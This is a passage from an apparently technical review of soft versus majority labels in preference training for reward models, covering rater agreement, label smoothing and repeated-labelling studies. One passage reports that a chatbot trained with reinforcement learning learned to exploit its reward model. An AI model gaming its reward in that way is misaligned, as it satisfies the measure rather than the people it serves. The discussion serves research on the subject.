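−[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)],

which is exactly the loss for a soft label of 0.7. Only the majority label discards the minority's votes.

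*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the same for a method that draws one vote at random for each item at the start of every pass through the data. The expected loss and training step match those of the vote share, but single steps vary more. If the model currently predicts 0.5 for the seven-to-three comparison, the vote share gives a slope of −0.2. A sampled vote gives −0.5 seven times in ten and +0.5 three times in ten, which also averages −0.2.

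One experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people sorted into ten categories. An image classifier was trained on 8,000 of the photographs and tested on the rest. Its score was the cross-entropy of its predictions against the full distribution of human labels, where lower is better. Over ten runs, training on the vote share scored 0.510 and training on sampled votes scored 0.505, a difference well within chance. Training on majority labels scored 0.728. With all three methods, the classifier chose the most popular category in 86% to 87% of cases, but majority labels made it worse at predicting when people disagree.

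One of their checks is relevant to preference datasets, where a comparison often has a single vote that never changes. The score was 0.503 when they drew new votes on every pass, and it worsened to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when they kept each vote for 5, 10 and 50 passes. The expected loss is the same in every case, but a model that sees the same vote repeatedly can memorise it. Training on single votes therefore approximates training on the vote share only if the model learns patterns across comparisons before it memorises individual votes.

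### Training on a handful of votes

CIFAR-10H has about 50 votes per image, which is more than preference datasets usually have for each comparison. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also simulated smaller panels by drawing between 5 and 50 votes for each image from that image's vote distribution. They tried using the votes in turn, one per pass, as well as sampling them at random.

| Votes per image | Vote share as target | Votes sampled at random | Votes used in turn |
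|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Training on single votes did better than training on the exact share in every row, and so did a third version that used the votes in a different order. The gains were somewhat larger on images where the few votes poorly matched the full distribution, which suggests that models trained on the exact share of a small panel fit more of its random error. The evidence is weak, because each setting had only five runs and none of the twelve comparisons remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three methods also scored worse with 50 votes than with 25. More votes shouldn't make scores worse, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are probably due to chance.

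The usual remedy for small panels is to smooth the counts by adding imaginary votes. If h of n raters prefer A and the developer adds a imaginary votes to each side, the target becomes

(h + a) / (n + 2a).

With a = 1, this is the expected share in the whole population if every possible share was equally likely before the vote.

| Votes for A and B | Vote share | Smoothed share | Reward gap from smoothed share |
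|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 10 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 2.40 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Smoothing makes every gap finite, and the gap for a unanimous vote then grows with the number of raters. It still estimates the share of people who prefer A, so it has the same limits as the vote share on questions of fact. The right value of a depends on the dataset. If most comparisons have a clear favourite, half an imaginary vote on each side may be enough.

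Smoothing can also do harm when a model already averages over many comparisons. If responses of a certain type win seven of every ten single votes, smoothing each vote to 0.67 or 0.33 lowers the average target from 0.7 to 0.57 and the reward gap from 0.85 to 0.27. Smoothing therefore biases votes that were noisy but right on average.

Halpern and colleagues prove that when models are scored by squared error, using n votes instead of the whole population adds the same amount, the sampling variance of the vote share, to every model's expected error. The model that predicts the population best therefore still has the lowest expected error. With enough comparisons, a developer can train on raw shares from small panels.

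Uniform label smoothing is a cruder technique that moves every hard label towards an even split by the same amount, however the raters voted. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's main test it scored 0.626, better than majority labels but well short of the vote share. It reduced the model's overall confidence without helping it identify which images were ambiguous. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.21, compared with 0.29 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.39 for the one trained on vote shares.

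### The argument that disagreement is the right answer

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people legitimately disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their answers rather than a single true label. A classifier outputs a probability for each category, so a developer who trains it on only one category per example discards information that it could have expressed.

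The experiments compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels, using three datasets. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, POPQUORN has an average of 6.7 votes per text on how polite it is, and the third is a selection from CIFAR-10H with many ambiguous images. Each version trained a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained model and was run ten times.

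| Dataset | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, vote share | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

On all three datasets, training on vote shares instead of majority labels reduced the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions are from the raters' distribution. The reduction was 32% on the images, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on POPQUORN. The average is therefore about 20%, although the paper gives it as 32%. Accuracy rose clearly on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two. Models trained on majority labels also started to overfit earlier.

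These results are good evidence for using soft labels to predict how people will answer. They are less helpful for deciding whether those people are right, because the KL divergence measures how closely a model's predictions match the raters' votes. In the lease example, where most raters trusted an invented court case, a model with a divergence of zero would reproduce their mistake in the same proportion. Singh and colleagues limit their claim to legitimate disagreement, so it applies only once someone has established that the disagreement is legitimate. Their models are also classifiers, so no later stage of training uses the predictions as measures of how much better one response is than another.

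### Graded answers and the unbiasedness assumption

In preference training, raters can give finer answers than a choice between A and B. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for "better" and 0.5 for "same", and uses it as a soft label. It assumes only that, for every comparison, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, raters could answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

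Under this assumption, single votes, graded answers and exact population shares all give the same expected cross-entropy loss, because that loss depends only on the average label. Finer labels vary less around that average. The paper proves that they leave a model less room to fit noise, which should help when data is limited.

Real raters may well break the assumption. If they all notice that one explanation of the moon's phases is a little clearer, they may all answer "slightly better". If that answer counts as 0.75, the average is 0.75, but the share of raters who prefer the clearer explanation is 1. The paper suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Raters would then have to predict how people would vote, which is a different task from judging the responses.

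The experiments don't test how people would handle this, because a large existing reward model supplied all the labels. The researchers turned the gaps between its rewards into probabilities and drew coarser labels that satisfied the assumption by construction. They trained two small models, one Llama and one Gemma, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Label | Llama, accuracy on RewardBench | Gemma, accuracy on RewardBench |
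|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| One sampled vote | 76.7% | 82.4% |

The gain of about five percentage points on RewardBench is substantial, and RewardBench is independent of the training labels. But the hard labels here are single votes, which are much noisier than the majority label of a panel. The experiment supports replacing a noisy vote with a precise probability when a good source of probabilities exists. On new comparisons from the training dataset, the choice of labels made almost no difference, with accuracy always between 93% and 94%.

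A second experiment replaced some comparisons with ties, keeping the total at 32,768. Even when three quarters were ties, RewardBench accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, rising from 76.6% to 77.5% for Llama and falling from 83.2% to 82.4% for Gemma. Developers often discard ties, but this result is some reason to keep them, since a tie trains the model to predict a small gap between two responses.

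### Using the vote share as a weight

A vote share can also tell the training algorithm how much attention to pay to a comparison. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) does this in direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO uses the loss −log σ(Δ) for the winning response. The geometric version multiplies the gap by 2t − 1, where t is the soft label of the winner:

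L = −log σ((2t − 1)Δ).

If t is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If t is 0.5, the loss is constant, so the comparison has no effect. If t is 0.7, the multiplier is 0.4. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upwards at different gap sizes when the vote is seven to three.

| Current reward gap | Majority label | Vote share in the cross-entropy loss | Geometric version |
|---|---|---|---|
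| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

The cross-entropy loss widens the gap until it reaches 0.85 and narrows it beyond that point. The geometric version starts just as gently but keeps widening the gap without limit, much like training on a majority label with smaller steps. It uses the vote share as a weight rather than as a target to predict. RGPO, which weights comparisons by how much reliable raters agree, uses its adjusted vote share in much the same way.

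The paper supports this with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses. The training data cluster around two of them, one of which has a low reward. A model that fits the vote shares still produces the low-reward response most often, because that response was so likely at the start. Ordinary DPO and the geometric version exaggerate the gaps between responses, which moves more probability to better ones.

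The optimal-policy formula explains this result and suggests another remedy, which is to lower the penalty weight. Suppose a chatbot initially writes B nine times as often as A, and 70% of raters prefer A. With a penalty weight of 1, the vote share multiplies the odds of A by 2.3, so the chatbot still chooses A only 21% of the time. With a weight of 0.25, the multiplier is 30 and the chatbot chooses A 77% of the time. Lowering the weight multiplies every reward gap by the same factor, so a comparison that divided the raters still has less influence than one on which they agreed. The toy problem is therefore as much a reason to reconsider the penalty as to abandon accurate shares.

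In the experiments with chatbots, Google's PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels in place of human votes. The paper reports that soft labels led to more preferable responses than binary labels did, and that the improvement over the cross-entropy version was largest when most labels indicated only moderate confidence. Success was judged by whether responses were preferred, so the results show a better way to follow an AI model's preferences, but they don't show whether those preferences were correct. The paper also finds that models that predicted the preference labels more accurately didn't necessarily write better responses.

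### Separating disagreement from quality

The Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the reward gap. Raters who are split over two excellent but very different answers produce the same gap as raters who can hardly tell two dull answers apart.

Halpern and colleagues train sets of reward models that avoid this. In each set, the first model learns the vote shares, each later model learns the error left by the earlier ones, and the method gives each model a weight. A share of 0.7 no longer requires a small gap, because models with 70% of the weight can favour A by any amount while the rest favour B.

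Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, three with human votes and one with votes from ten reward models. Two to four models together predicted held-out vote shares better than any single reward model that always sides with the majority. This is a low bar because such a model can only answer 1 or 0, so its squared error on a seven-to-three comparison is at least 0.09. An ordinary reward model trained on vote shares could predict 0.7 from a reward gap of about 0.85 and have no error, but Halpern and colleagues don't compare their ensemble with one. The result shows that a few models can represent a divided population, but it doesn't show which response is better, because the models were judged only against vote shares.

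Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, keep a single model but have it predict two numbers for each response, an average reward r and a standard deviation s for how much people's opinions vary. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve much like the logistic function. A vote share of 0.7 fits an average difference of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or an average difference of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that votes alone can't distinguish these cases, because multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged.

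They solve this by adding information that doesn't come from comparisons. For each response, they ask whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one, and they prove that these two "anchors" are enough to determine both numbers. In the experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek's language models acting as judges.

Adding Skywork's anchors raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref from 71.7% with plain vote shares to 82.1%. However, Skywork's own reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the smaller model may have improved just by learning from a much better one. Predicting a standard deviation without anchors gave results similar to the plain model's, as we should expect if votes don't contain the missing information.

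### When majority labels did better

Fang and colleagues also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels from the same panels, which makes this one of the most direct comparisons of the two. Here are some of their accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training data | Model size | Vote share | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% |
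| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% |

Majority labels produced the more accurate model in three of these eight comparisons. The largest difference is the least informative, because the small model trained on MultiPref's vote shares did worse than a coin toss and had hardly learned the task. MultiPref has four votes per comparison, and they are often divided, so most of its soft labels train the model to give the two responses similar scores. A small model with about 8,000 examples may need a stronger signal. The table has no error bars, and differences of one or two points could easily be chance. These results don't support a general rule that soft labels produce more accurate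 reward models.

The evidence on confidence favors vote shares more consistently, though not in every case. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref had a cross-entropy of 0.58 with vote shares and 0.90 with majority labels. Always predicting 0.5 would have scored 0.69, so the model did worse than that with majority labels, even though it picked the right response 69% of the time. But the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data had a lower squared error on RewardBench with majority labels.

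Fang and colleagues then used the 3-billion-parameter models to improve a small chatbot in two ways. When they generated up to 64 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score, vote shares and majority labels gave similar results. When they used the scores in reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained with majority labels soon got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model, while the one trained with vote shares was less affected. We should expect this difference because only reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps between scores, which majority labels exaggerate.

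These tests measured agreement with an AI judge, because they scored responses with another reward model, UltraRM-13b, which was trained on the AI-labelled UltraFeedback dataset. The penalty weight was only 0.02. At that weight, the formula multiplies the odds by more than a billion billion for a gap of 0.85, so the length of the run presumably limited the chatbot's drift more than the penalty did.

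### More votes or more comparisons

A developer who wants soft labels needs several votes on each comparison and can then afford fewer comparisons. Suppose the aim is to learn how often people prefer responses of a certain type. The true vote share averages 0.7 but varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.2. With n comparisons and m votes on each, the variance of the estimate is

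0.04/n + 0.17/(nm).

The first term comes from differences between comparisons and the second from differences between raters. With a budget of 1,000 votes, the second term is the same however the developer divides them among comparisons, but the first shrinks as n grows. A thousand votes spread over 100 comparisons give an estimate about as accurate as 370 votes on separate comparisons. If new comparisons cost nothing, collecting one vote on each is best.

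There are good reasons to depart from this. The calculation depends on the model averaging over comparisons, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's test with fixed votes shows how much worse a model can do if it memorises them. The Dawid-Skene model can estimate a rater's accuracy only if several raters judge the same comparison. New prompts and responses may also be expensive, for example if specialists have to write them.

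Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, provide some evidence on the trade-off. Their method uses agreement between raters to rank comparisons, and trains the reward model to give wider gaps to comparisons with more agreement. For two comparisons with gaps Δ₁ and Δ₂, where raters agreed more on the first, the model maximises

e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1) × e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1).

The first factor is the probability of ranking the first comparison above both the second and an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. The second factor is the probability of ranking the second comparison above the imaginary one, which is σ(Δ₂), the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Agreement therefore determines the order of the gaps but not their exact size. The method still assumes that more agreement means a bigger improvement, which is wrong for the spelling correction that every rater preferred.

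Kaufmann and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, repeating each experiment 30 times. One randomly selected rater supplied the choice between the responses, and all four supplied the agreement score, with clear preferences counting twice as much as slight ones. On RewardBench 2, the method scored 55.6%, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training on the choices alone. Replacing agreement with the selected rater's stated strength of preference gave 53.2%, which isn't a significant gain. Ranking by how quickly raters answered gave 47.2%, no better than a random ranking.

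They also measured how often the trained models matched the majority's choice on held-out MultiPref comparisons. With half the training data, the method matched it 75.4% of the time and ordinary training 71.2%. But ordinary training reached 74.2% when it stopped after two passes through the data instead of three, so most of the method's advantage came from avoiding overfitting. Stopping early didn't help on RewardBench 2.

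The method matched ordinary training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer comparisons, but it needed four votes on each, so it used 2.8 times as many votes in total. It saves money only if preparing a comparison costs more than six times as much as collecting a vote. The ordinary model was also trained on just one of the four votes, and Kaufmann and colleagues didn't train a version on the vote share, so some of the gain may come from the extra votes rather than from the ranking. None of these experiments tests whether a developer with a fixed budget would get a better model from four votes per comparison or from one vote each on four times as many comparisons.

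## Repeated-labelling studies of rater noise

A developer who collects four votes on a comparison usually gets them from four different people. If the votes are split, the developer can't tell whether the raters want different things or were all unsure and might vote differently tomorrow. Asking the same raters again helps to separate these explanations.

### What a second vote from the same rater adds

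Let q be the probability that a particular rater chooses response A on a particular comparison. It is close to 0 or 1 if the rater has a firm view, and 0.5 if the rater is completely undecided. If the rater votes twice and has forgotten the first vote by the time of the second, the two votes agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Two different raters from a population with vote share p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging the first expression over raters and subtracting the second gives

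self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × Var(q),

where Var(q) is the variance of q from one rater to another. If the raters are all alike, people disagree with themselves as often as they disagree with one another. Here are three populations with a vote share of 0.7:

| Population | Same rater, asked twice | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 1.00 | 0.58 |
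| Half choose A 90% of the time, half 50% of the time | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.58 |

A dataset with one vote per rater contains only the information in the last column, which is the same for all three.

Having raters repeat many comparisons also helps distinguish careless raters from ambiguous comparisons. A rater who keeps changing their answers while the others stick to theirs is probably careless. If most raters change their answers on the same few comparisons, those comparisons are ambiguous.

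### Correcting agreement for chance

Raters who guess still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is the agreement rate and e is the rate we would expect if both raters kept their own proportions of answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 comparisons. If each chooses the response on the left half the time, they would agree by chance on 50% of comparisons (e = 0.5), so kappa is 0.4. Suppose instead the left response always comes from a better chatbot and each rater chooses it 80% of the time. They would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, so if they still agree on 70, kappa is only 0.06.

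Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all their judgements fall in one category. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked test materials for a benchmark. They agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgements about whether a preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. They also agreed on 99.5% of 200 judgements about whether pairs were properly matched, but kappa was 0 because one of them accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) warns of a similar effect when one chatbot wins most of the comparisons.

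If the order of the responses is random and raters can't call a tie, the agreement expected by chance, e, is about 0.5, so kappa is about 2a − 1, where a is the observed agreement. The Dawid-Skene model infers raters' accuracy from this quantity.

### Measured agreement rates

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported that its training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time on the company's early dataset of helpful and harmless responses. If chance agreement is 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.46 and 0.26. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave comparisons from Anthropic's dataset to 50 people online, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time.

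Newer studies often let raters call a tie, which makes the rates harder to compare. *TaP* (2025) had people compare chatbot responses to 300 prompts. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per comparison. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas.

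| Study | Same answer | No opposite preferences | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Almost 80% | Not given | Not given |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 44% | 90% | Not given |

The people who compared research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time, but they seldom preferred opposite ideas. Most of their disagreements were between a preference and a tie, and counting those answers as compatible raises agreement to 90%. Either figure alone may mislead a developer, since 44% suggests frequent conflict and 90% suggests that the raters nearly always agree.

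People tend to agree more when the question is more specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether a response broke a stated rule, and pairs of raters agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. The correlation may be that high partly because some responses were obviously much worse than others.

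### What divided raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual votes in two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four raters who either chose a response, marking it slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, in which three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The difference between a rater's two scores serves as that rater's preference. The standard release of HelpSteer2 omits comparisons with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues restored them.

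Agreement between raters was low in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They called a comparison divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one of the preferences was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were.

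To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 comparisons with split ratings from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 from each dataset.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
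| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a comparison can be assigned several causes. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. Another prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server and the other showed a command prompt and waited for input, both of which are sensible readings of the prompt.

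Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt contribute to more than 75% of cases. The table makes it hard to treat all minority votes as errors. But the researchers inferred the causes from the responses, without asking raters for their reasons or having them vote again. A rater who sees merit in both necklace answers might choose the long one today and the short one next week. The samples were also small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

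### How reward models treat a split vote

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons. One model, trained on the combined scores from HelpSteer2, predicted a helpfulness score for each response. The two responses' scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.22 when raters were divided. When some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, the average difference was 1.34, which is closer to the figure for an agreed winner than to the figure for a tie.

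In a test by Zhang and colleagues, training reward models on every vote instead of the majority label didn't help them identify comparisons that divided raters. Training on every vote should narrow the gap between the two responses' rewards on those comparisons. The test measured how often a divided comparison had a smaller reward gap than one that wasn't divided, where chance is 50%. For Bradley-Terry models trained on MultiPref, the figure was 46% with majority labels and 44% with every vote. For HelpSteer2, it was 48% and 49%. Training on every vote made the MultiPref model less confident even when raters agreed, lowering its average predicted preference on those comparisons from 0.79 to 0.67.

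A single score can't distinguish split opinion from agreement on a tie, so Zhang and colleagues then trained models to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. This raised the detection figure to 62% for MultiPref and to between 58% and 65% for HelpSteer2, which is useful but far from reliable. Accuracy at predicting individual votes hardly changed.

An AI judge named a winner about as often when MultiPref's raters were divided (74% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73%), and it named one in 43% of the ties. One of the new models also rated how divisive the prompts in another benchmark, WildBench, were. In 21 of the 50 it rated most divisive, one chatbot complied with the request and another refused. In all 21 cases, WildBench's AI judge preferred the chatbot that complied.

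### Asking the same people again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

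If every change is a switch to the other response, 68% is how often we would expect someone to repeat their choice if they pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counts as a change but not a reversal. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of at least ten percentage points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

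People are more consistent on some other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every new score was within one point of the old one. AI raters also sometimes give different verdicts when the order changes. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave consistent verdicts on the significance and clarity of research ideas only 72% to 76% of the time.

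Wu tested whether people remember what they chose. In each of four trials, participants picked the better of two responses. The next page presented the other response as their choice and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Participants did not notice the swap in 91% of the 200 trials. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

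The experiment suggests that a plausible written reason is poor evidence that the rater thought carefully about the vote. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants saw only one response on the second page, and some gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually chosen.

### Careless or undecided

A rater who changes an answer may have been careless or may have had no strong preference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. On a second viewing, even a careful rater guesses with probability δ. The two votes then agree with probability

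½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

They propose using this to monitor raters when there is no correct answer to check against. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is careful 90% of the time will repeat about 91% of their votes, and one who is careful 60% of the time will repeat 77%. Comparing the raters with an expert shows a much smaller difference on questions of taste. If 70% of careful raters and 70% of experts would choose A, the first rater will agree with the expert 57% of the time and the second 55%, so the developer would need a very large number of comparisons to tell them apart.

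However, self-agreement depends on the product η(1 − δ), so it can't separate the two causes. The 68% from the memory study is equally consistent with a rater who chooses at random on 64% of comparisons and always repeats their choice on the rest, and with a rater who is always careful but has to guess 64% of the time on a second viewing. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for careful raters. That seems doubtful for close comparisons, because people judging answers to their own questions have some reason to pay attention and still change their minds.

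Carelessness also distorts the vote share as a measure of taste. If 70% of raters would prefer A when careful, but raters choose at random a fifth of the time, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. The target reward gap, which is the log-odds of the share, falls from 0.85 to 0.66. Even if every rater would prefer A when careful, the expected share is only 0.90.

The usual accuracy checks may not reveal that label errors have shrunk the reward gap. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap of a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing about 33% did the same for a model with 2 billion. The smaller model still picked the right response more than 61% of the time when 30% of the labels were reversed. The formulas predict this pattern. Reversing 30%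 of votes lowers the share preferring A from 0.7 to 0.58 and the reward gap from 0.85 to 0.32, but A stays ahead. Errors concentrated on close comparisons did much more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the models learned almost nothing useful.

### Scores that change with time and wording

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets used scales of about 100 points. A pair of ratings counted as inconsistent if the same person had scored similar material at least 15 points apart. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

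The PRISM figure is uncertain. An appendix gives 54.9%, based on 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Those pairs appear to be matched by their prompts, so they may include different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same chatbot.

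In the 44 cases Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a rater's two scores for the same exchange were 35 points apart on average. One person scored "Hello" and a friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers judge that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases, formed one on the spot in 14, misread the task in four, and had a real but unsettled view in one. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these counts don't show how common each kind is among all ratings.

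Unstable scores also don't always mean unstable votes. The person who scored the greeting at 10 and 100 may not have known how to score a greeting, and might still choose it over a rude reply every time.

The wording test used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a person's two harm scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

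The averages show two different problems. For a pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average hardly moved, from 48.2 to 49.3. Individual changes cancelled out, and collecting more votes would deal with them. For the reactor prompts, 24% changed by that much and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. More raters would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely. (One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some people may have seen a real difference.)

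### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The remaining raters give harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. In simulated panels of five raters, described in an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

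The researchers measured consistency without using repeated answers. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. A low ratio counts as consistent.

Removing raters with a high ratio could easily bias the result. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 10 to every prompt about money, and another gives 90 to a request for bomb instructions and 10 to a question about medieval swords. The first rater has a ratio near 0 and looks perfectly consistent. The second may have a ratio near 1 and seem to answer at random, even though only the second is paying attention to what each prompt asks. Without raters like the second, the panel would condemn whole topics, which would raise harm scores and change verdicts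 even if nobody had made a mistake.

Raters who were more inconsistent gave lower harm scores on average (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive, but the same correlation would appear if the measure gave higher inconsistency scores to people who make finer distinctions. A fairer test would remove raters who contradict themselves on repeated prompts and compare the result with removing the same number at random, since any smaller panel will change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

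### Mistakes, weak preferences and real differences

To find out how much disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, we need to know how often raters agree with themselves and with each other on the same comparisons. Most of these datasets measure only one. MultiPref has several raters but no repeated judgements, and in the memory study only one person judged each pair.

Dsouza and Kovatchev come closest to measuring agreement both within and between raters. Each of their students chose between pairs of responses and, at a different time, scored the same responses separately from 1 to 5. A student's choice matched their own scores in 60% of cases, and the direct choices of two different students matched in 59%. With these figures, the formula for Var(q) leaves almost no room for lasting differences between students.

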